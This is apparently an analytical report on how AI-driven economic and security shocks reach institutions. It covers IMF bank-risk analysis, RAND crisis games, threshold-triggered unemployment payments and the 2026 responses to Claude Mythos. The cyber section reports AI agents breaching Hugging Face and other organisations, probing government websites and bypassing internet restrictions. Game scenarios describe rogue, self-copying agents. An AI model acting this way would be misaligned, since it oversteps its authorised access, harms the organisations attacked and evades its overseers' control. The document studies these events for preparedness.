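A bank supervisor can't estimate a bank's losses from a 1.1% fall in global GDP alone. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to data-centre companies and would lose 40% of any loan that defaulted. If the chance of default is 2%, its expected loss is $80 million. If a collapse in confidence raises that chance to 20%, the expected loss is $800 million. A bank with no such loans might lose little from the same collapse, at least until its borrowers began to lose sales.

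Supervisors therefore need to know who has lent to whom, and Barhoumi and colleagues recommend collecting this information before a crisis. They also want supervisors to run stress tests of whether banks could survive a fall in the value of AI companies. They suggest that central banks consider emergency loans to the most important investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system too, because much of the money comes from them. These loans would carry strict conditions so that the promise of rescue doesn't encourage recklessness.

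Jason Wu of the IMF described how losses could build up if AI companies fail to earn enough. Their shares would lose value, they might struggle to repay their debts, and revenue that customers had promised them might never arrive. A stress test that covered only banks' shareholdings would miss the losses from debt and missing revenue.

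## RAND's crisis games

In RAND's crisis games, players act as the officials who would have to respond to an AI shock, whereas the IMF's workshop groups discussed what governments might do about one. Within two hours, the players hear about an invented emergency, argue about it and recommend a response.

RAND calls its crisis-game method "The Day After". Millot, Molander and Wilson used it in *“The Day After...” Study* (1993) to examine how nuclear weapons might spread after the Cold War. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an invented attack on computer networks. The early games ended by taking players back to the day before the crisis to consider what could have prevented it, and some of the AI games keep that step.

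### How a game works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail. Ten to 16 people take part, and they don't need to prepare. They usually play a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the US president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The player who speaks for the Treasury, for example, represents its interests but doesn't have to imitate the real secretary. In some groups, players have no official roles and draw on their own professional experience.

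The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today. An expert briefs the players, who then discuss their aims and the options that their fictional staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes direction. The players respond again and look back at their first decisions. RAND has written the second turn in advance, so nothing the players decide in the first turn can prevent it.

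Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several runs of a scenario, looking for the questions players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had already written. For example, it counts as a result if group after group asks how many people have lost their jobs to AI and nobody can answer. The analysts can't tell whether a group's policy would have worked, because the game never simulates its effects.

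RAND keeps the format short so that it can repeat the games with different people. According to Girven, who works on the games at RAND, the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by late 2025, for more than 1,400 player hours. That comes to about 13 players per game.

### Twenty-six games about the economy

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) combines the results of 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society. In both scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", very advanced AI severely disrupts the economy.

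The Business and Civil Society scenario also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, so its crisis seems to involve control of the AI as well as jobs. The two reports cover overlapping periods and may include some of the same games, so a finding that appears in both may have only one source.

In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could handle. Unemployment insurance works best when people can soon find another job like the one they lost. In most American states it lasts no more than 26 weeks, which would be little help to an accountant if every accounting firm were cutting staff.

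The problem of lost tax revenue also came up in the games, as it did in the Citrini memo and the IMF workshop. Suppose a worker who paid $20,000 a year in tax loses her job and receives $18,000 a year in benefits. The government is then $38,000 a year worse off, more than twice the cost of the benefits. For a million such workers, the gap is $38 billion a year.

The company whose product causes the shock may know better than anyone in government how far it will go. In the security scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an American company tells the government that it has built AGI and asks for support. Players wanted some way to check the claim. In an economic crisis, the Treasury might want to tax such a company just when the Pentagon needs its help.

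Competition with China came up in the economic games and is central to Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Across six runs, players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI, while those more worried about threats to humanity would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The same disagreement could block a response to unemployment, because a rule that slows the replacement of office workers might also slow the companies competing with China.

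Job losses can also become a security problem. In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and jobs in an online influence campaign, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players thought the campaign succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. State and local officials may have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Unlike the effects in the legal example at the beginning, these security effects come late, after people have lost their jobs. RAND therefore recommends retraining to protect national security.

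### A trigger for emergency payments

Sytsma recommends emergency fiscal tools that start when displacement passes a threshold. These would take effect faster than a new transfer programme, which Chen estimated takes one to three years to set up, because Congress could debate them before the crisis. Some groups at the Partnership on AI's workshop wanted a similar trigger for unemployment insurance. The United States already has a limited version, which extends benefits in states where unemployment is high.

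Suppose Congress passes a law that gives unemployed office workers an extra $1,500 a month. The payments begin when the three-month average of office workers' unemployment rate is at least 1.5 percentage points above its 2026 average, which is 3.0% in this example.

| Month | Unemployment among office workers | Three-month average | Points above 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.2% | – | – |
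| February | 3.6% | – | – |
| March | 4.1% | 3.6% | 0.6 |
| April | 4.6% | 4.1% | 1.1 |
| May | 5.0% | 4.6% | 1.6 |

The May figures, published in early June, trigger the payments, so the first could go out in July. April's monthly rate was already high enough, but the trigger uses an average, which delays the payments by a month and prevents one odd reading from starting them. About 106 million Americans work in or are looking for office jobs, if the Anthropic Institute's share of 62.4% applies to a labour force of 170 million. At 5.0% unemployment, 5.3 million of them would qualify, and the payments would cost about $8 billion a month.

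The fixed baseline matters because it keeps payments going while unemployment stays high. A law that compared unemployment with the previous year's average would work in a short recession, but if AI kept the rate at 5.4% for good, the average would reach 5.4% within a year. The payments would then stop, even though unemployment had not fallen.

Congress might also want the payments to start only if AI is to blame. It could require unemployment to rise at least one percentage point more among office workers than among everyone else. If the increases are 1.6 and 0.3 points, the difference is 1.3 and the payments start. But displaced accountants may take delivery jobs, and shops may lose customers. If other workers' unemployment then rises by 1.0 point instead of 0.3, the difference is only 0.6 and nobody gets paid. The rule would fail in the kind of crisis that Citrini describes, where the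 damage spreads beyond office workers.

Asking employers why they cut jobs wouldn't work much better. US employers attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Partnership on AI, but critics suspect some of them of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts that correct over-hiring during the pandemic. Even if every claim is true, 100,000 people are only about 0.06% of the labour force. Once benefits depend on the stated reason, dismissed workers will press their employers to cite AI.

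It would be simpler to pay all unemployed people whatever the cause, since an accountant owes the same rent whether she loses her job to AI or to a recession. That still leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, a problem the Chicago survey's forecasts also raised. A second trigger based on the share of adults with a job would partly address this.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that thresholds can also delay action, because people disagree about where they lie and whether events have crossed them. The law can settle the second dispute in advance by naming the statistic and the agency that publishes it. Congress still has to agree on the number, and it can repeal the law if the payments cost more than expected.

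### Recurring behaviour in Intelligence Rising

RAND's players work together on one government's response. In Intelligence Rising, teams play rival governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. The teams react to each other's moves. A game lasts four or five hours on average.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgements questioned the three lead facilitators, and twelve patterns emerged from their answers.

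Governments usually reacted slowly to events instead of anticipating them, which tended to make the situation less stable. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. They generally sided with their own country, so the race split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Teams usually cooperated only when a government made them, through nationalisation in China or a partnership with companies in the United States. Even then, they often deceived each other. American elections disrupted long-term strategy.

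Thefts of models and algorithms were among the most common events, as in *AI 2027*. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

The game's rules produce some of this. Players in a game about a race will probably race, so their doing so is poor evidence about real governments. Patterns that the setting doesn't encourage as strongly are more interesting. For example, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often but didn't determine the outcome.

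The evidence also consists of what three people remembered and found important. They became much more worried about war over AI during those four years. They may have learned of a real risk from the games, but watching almost 200 hours of simulated AI races could make anyone worry, whatever the actual risk.

### Who decides in Europe

RAND also combined the results of 17 games that it held in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026 to identify what Europe would need in an AI crisis. The institutional problem there is different because American players can advise one president, who commands the armed forces and can order federal agencies to act, while no one in the European Union has those powers.

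According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Geopolitics of AGI*, the EU is slow in geopolitical crises because it relies on consensus. National governments also control many of the powers that would matter most, including defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. A plan for "the government" to disconnect a data centre would therefore have to specify which government.

The emergency payments would be harder to arrange too. Unemployment benefits and most taxes are national, so for an EU-wide trigger, member countries would have to agree on who pays when unemployment passes the threshold in Spain but not in Denmark. Each country could pass its own trigger, but those that import their AI would face the budget problem that the IMF's workshop described.

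### What a game can establish

Games are a good way to find out where officials lack the authority to act. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. For the emergency payments, they could ask which agency would send the money and whether it has the bank details of people who have never claimed benefits.

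One game is enough to raise such a question, but a lawyer must then check whether the power exists, because players may not know that the government already has it. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about a war game without rogue or advanced AI, describes a similar gap in federal authority during attacks on power grids, ports and banks. Closing that gap would be worthwhile even without an AI crisis.

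Games can also show what information decision-makers lack and where agencies' aims conflict. In Two Moonshots, players needed to know whether the first country to build AGI would have a lasting advantage, because their answers determined how much risk they would accept in relations with China. They lacked the evidence to settle this, and more discussion could not supply it.

A crisis game can't be used to estimate how likely the crisis is. RAND wrote severe disruption into the scenarios for all 26 economic games, so the players' warning about safety nets is a judgement about what would happen if that disruption came. It is weaker than a conditional forecast because nobody attached a probability or a date to it.

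RAND's staff wrote the scenarios, invited the players and interpreted the notes, so the 26 games are also not 26 independent tests. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. The mix of players also varied between runs. In one, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in another all 11 were current or former government officials. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts.

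Experience doesn't remove the problem, because people bring their own opinions into a role. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players also don't face voters or need Congress to approve a proposal such as $100 billion of emergency payments, so a game probably makes governments look more decisive than they are.

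The choice of scenarios can bias a game's results. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of emergency capabilities towards terrorism. They suggest choosing three yes-or-no factors in advance and writing a scenario for each of the eight combinations. Their trial covers cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and concentration of power, but not mass unemployment. For a set of economic scenarios, RAND could vary whether jobs disappear quickly, whether the profits stay in the country and whether investors remain confident.

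The designers' reply to much of this is that their goal is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". That is a fair answer to the objection that the crisis may never happen. But as with GO-Science's scenarios, a government that can't afford every preparation still has to choose which ones to make.

Mengesha and colleagues try to choose among capabilities without using probabilities, by counting the scenarios in which each would help. They compared several rules for ranking them, such as avoiding measures that could backfire or insuring only against the worst cases. Most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. A government could therefore start on those before agreeing on how likely each scenario is. The result is very tentative, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities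 and no more than two raters assessed each one.

### Have the games changed policy?

There is little public evidence that RAND's crisis games have changed policy. On its web page for the *“Day After” AGI Games*, RAND mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers and others but gives no example of a law, budget or plan that changed because of one. The games may still have had an effect, because serving officials have played and could have taken ideas back to their departments without leaving a public trace.

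The best precedents for an invented crisis shaping official plans come from planning scenarios, which closely resemble games. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency used the 15 national scenarios to draw up its list of the capabilities needed in an emergency, though those capabilities still need money and staff.

AI games have had a clearer influence on other forecasts. *AI 2027* drew on them and reached Vice President JD Vance, but nobody has shown that it changed what the government did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their own games that information alone is not enough to change how governments and companies handle AI.

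RAND could collect better evidence by asking players a year later which plans they had written or changed, and comparing their answers with those of officials who had accepted an invitation but had to wait for a place. If Congress passes a trigger for the emergency payments, the public record of hearings and drafts should show whether the idea came from the games or from the many economists who have proposed automatic benefits for ordinary recessions.

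## How the cyber capabilities of 2026 reached institutions

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Unlike the invented shocks that players respond to in RAND's crisis games, this one was real, and the dates on which companies, regulators and governments acted show how quickly it reached them.

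### A chain of 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack, from scouting the network to taking it over. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Long attacks, like long scenarios, are fragile because every step has to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish the attack about 3% of the time. At 96.3% per step it would finish about 30% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and at 98.4% about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how fairly steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden jump from outside.

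The test was easier than most real attacks. AISI gave the model access to a network that nobody was defending and didn't penalize it for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

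A newer version of the model soon passed that limit. On 13 May, the institute published results showing that it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation is weak evidence of progress, because a gap that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. Finishing the industrial simulation at all is better evidence.

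The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. On this one test, it equalled the version of Anthropic's Mythos that had caused alarm in April. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

### Responses to the capability

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Day counts in the table start from 7 April.

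| Date (2026) | Day | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic | Limits access to about 50 organisations |
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warn the heads of large banks |
| By 11 April | 4 | Bank of Canada | Meets large Canadian banks |
| By 11 April | 4 | White House | Supports holding back the public release |
| By 14 April | 7 | AISI | Publishes its test results, with security advice |
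| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic | Adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| By 16 July | 100 | US government | Has a new hub for reporting flaws in banks' systems |
| 21 July | 105 | Members of two House committees | Play a war game about AI and cyberattacks |
| 15 September | 161 | House Financial Services Committee | Questions the Treasury Secretary about AI |
| 6 October | 182 | Anthropic | Offers vetted security teams three levels of access |

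The first responses were fast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, whereas in *AI 2027* six months pass between a White House briefing and a sense of emergency there. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* reported that regulators consider every invited bank important to the stability of the financial system.

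But the count makes officials look faster than they were. Anthropic had already discussed the model with the US government, and some of its partners had been using it for several weeks, so the lag after the capability first existed was at least a few weeks. Chance also helped, because most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings, according to Business Standard's *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

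It's also unclear how far the government and Anthropic acted separately. Anthropic presented the restricted release as its own decision. But White House adviser Kevin Hassett included it among the steps the government was taking, and said the public release would wait until officials had clarified everything (quoted in Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*). A forecaster who counted these as two institutional responses might be counting one decision twice.

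The Federal Reserve warned banks about Anthropic's Mythos model without being able to use it. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported in July that the Fed had lacked access for at least three months, while other institutions had begun fixing their systems. JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could therefore learn things about the threat that the Fed, one of its supervisors, could not.

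Supervisors can write to banks about a danger without testing it themselves, but they will have more trouble judging whether a bank has fixed the right flaws or whether the developer has exaggerated what its product can do. AISI's tests helped supervisors check for exaggeration, which mattered because Anthropic had a commercial interest in the model's reputation.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. With about 50 partners, that is an average of roughly 200 each, or 25 a week over the eight weeks since the announcement. If a security team receives 25 serious reports a week and can fix 10, its backlog grows by 15 every week, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes it grow faster. Anthropic called checking, disclosing and fixing flaws the new bottleneck. It said many partners now also used the model to write repairs, which would help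 most where writing them takes longer than testing and installing them.

The basic security advice hardly changed. AISI told organisations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, and referred them to an existing scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Organisations that had neglected these measures for years now had less time to catch up.

**Payments.** The Citrini memo and the IMF's workshop described banks losing money because borrowers had lost their incomes. In 2026, officials worried about a more direct threat to banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money. Suppose a bank owes other banks $5 billion today and they owe it the same amount. If it can receive payments but not send them, the others are $5 billion short by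 the evening, even though no borrower has defaulted. An outage like this could cause serious trouble within a day, whereas Citrini's credit crisis takes more than a year to develop.

The government's new hub, Gold Eagle, collects information about vulnerabilities. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws to the hub. A bank that does so helps every other bank with the same software but may bear the legal risk alone. If the lawyer is right, the hub could formally exist long before it receives the most useful reports. Legal protection for banks that report would probably shorten this delay more than better software would.

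Members of Congress mostly spent the first six months learning about the problem. In July, they played American officials in a war game about a crisis over Taiwan, run by the Washington think tank CSIS. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The game examined what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, according to the committees' press release, carried by EIN Presswire. At a hearing in September, members of both parties raised worries about AI with Bessent (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*), but neither the hearing nor the war game required companies to do anything.

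The executive branch had stronger tools and used one of them, an export-control directive that suspended all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams, so the directive didn't keep models of this kind out of use for long.

### Responses to the incidents

In July, the concern shifted from AI agents' capabilities to their actions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

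Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the same month that its agents had probed US government websites.

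The second table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date (2026) | Day | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 4 | OpenAI | Identifies its agents as the probable attackers and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | 41 | OpenAI and outside investigators | Publish reports on the attack |
| 31 August | 46 | Anthropic | Announces a halt to outside cyber tests and a pause of several weeks in riskier training |
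| By 11 September | 57 | Senator Josh Hawley | Opens an inquiry into OpenAI |
| By 25 September | 71 | OpenAI | Pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models |
| 25 September | 71 | United States and China | Agree on a dialogue, and the US announces a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September | 75 | White House and six technology companies | Sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors |

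After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of the work that produces new models. They gave up more than Anthropic had under Project Glasswing, when it withheld one model from public sale for a time but kept developing others. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

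The division isn't exact. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra where that work didn't meet stricter controls, saying it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The stated reason was capability, but the pause came 18 days after OpenAI learned what its agents had done at Hugging Face.

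How quickly OpenAI responded in September depends on which event one counts from. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) gives the trigger as an incident on 20 September, which makes the lag at most five days. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links the pause to events in the summer, which makes the lag several weeks or more. A forecast that OpenAI would "respond within a week" could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which report is used.

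The diplomacy and the accord are the hardest to classify. The summer's AI incidents gave the U.S. and China an obvious reason to want a channel for discussing them, but Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a summit that also dealt with a wider rivalry. The accord came 175 days after the Mythos announcement and 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and could be a response to both. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

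### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran six sessions of its Cyber Surprise game in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the scenario. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can analyse, write and repair software. The United States then starts losing its secret access to Chinese networks, because the system is fixing the vulnerabilities that American spies had used. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

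Many players wanted to escalate. They considered sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. They also complained that they knew too little about the Chinese system, or even about how advanced American models were.

The game anticipated several things about 2026. Its shock begins with defence, as a country repairs its software unusually fast, and Project Glasswing also tried to repair software before attackers found the flaws. The game's targets included banking. The complaint about American models also applies to the Fed, which had to warn banks about a domestic product it couldn't examine.

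In the game, however, a rival state hides the system, whereas in April 2026 an American company announced its model and chose who could use it. Officials could learn that the model existed without spies, but they needed the company's cooperation. The game also couldn't show what a developer would do with temporary control over who could defend themselves.

The public record of those first months shows no comparable pressure to attack China, though secret operations would leave no public trace. The players' behaviour remains untested because it depended on China being ahead. Congress evidently still took the possibility seriously, since its July war game gave China a similar capability. Defense One (2026) reported that the players in that game had to judge whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

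### Robot Insurgency

In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025, the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

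Attribution mattered most to the players because it determined how they wanted to deal with China. If Beijing had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for fighting around Taiwan. If the agents had acted on their own, they wanted Beijing's help in locking down networks. As Smith and colleagues point out, the government could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help. Some measures made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

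The one-week lag in the game resembles the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI identified its agents seven days after the attack ended. This is probably a coincidence, since RAND needed some interval between turns and a week is convenient. At Anthropic, the earliest breach dated from April, and at least three months passed before the public heard of it. A planner who took the game's one week as typical would have greatly underestimated that delay.

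Smith and colleagues also reported that players expected to depend on AI companies, because most people with the necessary skills work there. This proved correct after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI itself worked out who was responsible and an outside investigation did not appear for more than five weeks. The players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China prepared in advance, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. This is the most impressive match between the game and real events, though it doesn't show that the game caused the agreement.

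The game greatly overstated the consequences. It featured worldwide attacks on water and power, whereas the incidents disclosed in 2026 were breaches of individual organisations and attempts to probe government sites. The game also posed the hardest version of the shutdown problem. Agents had spread to systems all over the world, and the players debated how to shut down other people's machines. In 2026, developers could stop at least some of the activity by pausing their own tests and training, and the decision they faced was often whether to do so.

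Both games placed their players in the National Security Council. This setting suited a decision about war with China, but it left out bank lawyers, partner programmes and most of the bargaining over access. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games that came closer to the problem of access, played with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In these games, governments relied on what the developer chose to share, and negotiations were too slow. Because the report appeared in July, it is better evidence that others recognised the problem than that anyone foresaw it.

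### How much credit the games deserve

These matches can make RAND's record look better than it is, because they are the two closest to later events out of nine scenarios it had run by late 2025. If each scenario had an independent 20% chance of resembling some real event within a year, at least two would match about 56% of the time. A fair assessment would also count the scenarios that matched nothing. Besides Cyber Surprise, RAND lists games about European energy and about energy on the Korean Peninsula, for example.

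Players in the games predicted institutional weaknesses better than events. They said officials would know too little about the models, depend on private companies and lack a prepared plan. The Fed's lack of access supports the first two predictions. Such weaknesses are easier to foresee because they exist before the crisis, much like Wack's predetermined elements.

### One attacker and many defenders

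Because a cyber capability can do harm before it is widely used, every organisation with access adds to the risk. If each one has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or letting someone steal it, the chance of at least one failure among 50 organisations is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. It rises to 18% with 200 organisations and more than 99% with 5,000. The numbers are invented, but this growth in risk is why Anthropic expanded access in stages even though it wanted defenders to have the model quickly.

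Job losses depend on wide adoption, so the speed of the April warning to banks about Mythos is no reason to forecast that accountants will lose their jobs sooner. The warning was also fast because regulators had only a handful of bank chiefs to gather and the authority to summon them, and because the announcement gave everyone a clear date to react to. Mass unemployment would involve thousands of employers and probably have no clear start date, so a labour minister might spend months arguing about whether it had begun.

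Even in cyber conflict, a new capability doesn't automatically produce large effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) notes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He argues that AI will ease some of the limits on these operations, including the shortage of expert staff, but not all equally. The first six months after Mythos are too short a period to show which view of the danger is right, and nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

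The defensive side of the case is a better guide to the rest of the economy than the offensive side, because repairs require wide adoption. Each organisation has to find out which flaws affect it, test the fixes and install them without breaking anything. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need access to the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Anthropic's programme had reached about 0.1% of them eight weeks after the announcement.

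## Where the projections agree and differ

Large banks received the warning about Mythos within a day, but most organisations that needed such a model for repairs were still waiting for one eight weeks later. Much of the disagreement between the seven projections is about which of these speeds the rest of the economy will follow.

| Projection | Assumed shock | Main channel | Adoption lag | Reinstatement | Policy response | Probabilities |
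|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI automates AI research during 2027 | Security and government | None inside the developer; about half a year from Agent-5 to broad job losses | Some new jobs by late 2026 | Part of the plot, with two endings | Only in separate forecasts of key dates |
| Citrini memo | Coding agents copy business software by mid-2026 | Spending, then credit | About a year to a recession | Close to zero | Almost none | No |
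| Anthropic Institute | AI can affect 20–50% of work by 2030 | Hiring and wages | People use AI for 20–60% of that work by 2030 | 0 to 0.5 new tasks per automated task | Left out | No |
| Chicago survey | Slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030 | Up to respondents | Up to respondents; economists often expected a long one | Up to respondents | Separate questions on six policies | Yes |
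| GO-Science | Three levels of capability in 2030 | Jobs and public services | From electricity's pace to an unprecedented one | Many new jobs in Augmented Growth, few in Transformation Economy | No new British policy | No |
| IMF | Human-level AI within five years, or a loss of investor confidence | Credit, trade and public budgets | A slow and a fast version with the same AI | No figure | Workshop groups discussed each version with and without one | No |
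| RAND's economic games | Very advanced AI severely disrupts the economy | Jobs, then safety nets | Over before play begins | No figure | Up to the players | No |

In most of the projections, office workers lose jobs or income before manual workers do. Projections that cover national income tend to show owners of capital gaining at the expense of workers, and those that cover public budgets show tax revenue falling as benefit claims rise.

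Some of this agreement comes from shared assumptions and overlapping contributors. The Anthropic Institute's model assumes that AI affects only cognitive work, so it was very unlikely to show electricians suffering most. Anton Korinek contributed to three of the projections, those of the Anthropic Institute, GO-Science and the IMF.

The projections differ on reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, partly because its historical rate has varied. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but appeared only about half as fast as tasks were automated from 1987 to 2017. At the later rate, the net loss of human work by 2030 in their extreme scenario would be 13.5% of all work instead of 27%. Nobody has yet measured the rate of reinstatement for AI, though there is some evidence on adoption.

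### The case for a long lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call this their median outcome but haven't assigned probabilities to it.

Their first premise is that AI has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations, habits and laws change to make use of them. A sudden improvement at the first stage doesn't have to cause a sudden change at the last. Two exceptions are capabilities that matter before many people use them, such as hacking, and developers who benefit most from using their own AI, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Neither exception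 helps much in predicting employment at ordinary companies, such as the number of accountants at a supermarket chain.

The second premise is that people are slow to trust new methods with dangerous decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a tool from the company Epic for warning hospitals of sepsis did well in internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

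That is a good argument about hospitals, but it is weaker for the jobs that Citrini and the Anthropic Institute worry about, because a mistake in a sales email or a draft budget is usually easy to fix.

Third, organisations change slowly even when nothing dangerous is involved. Electricity was slow to raise productivity because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

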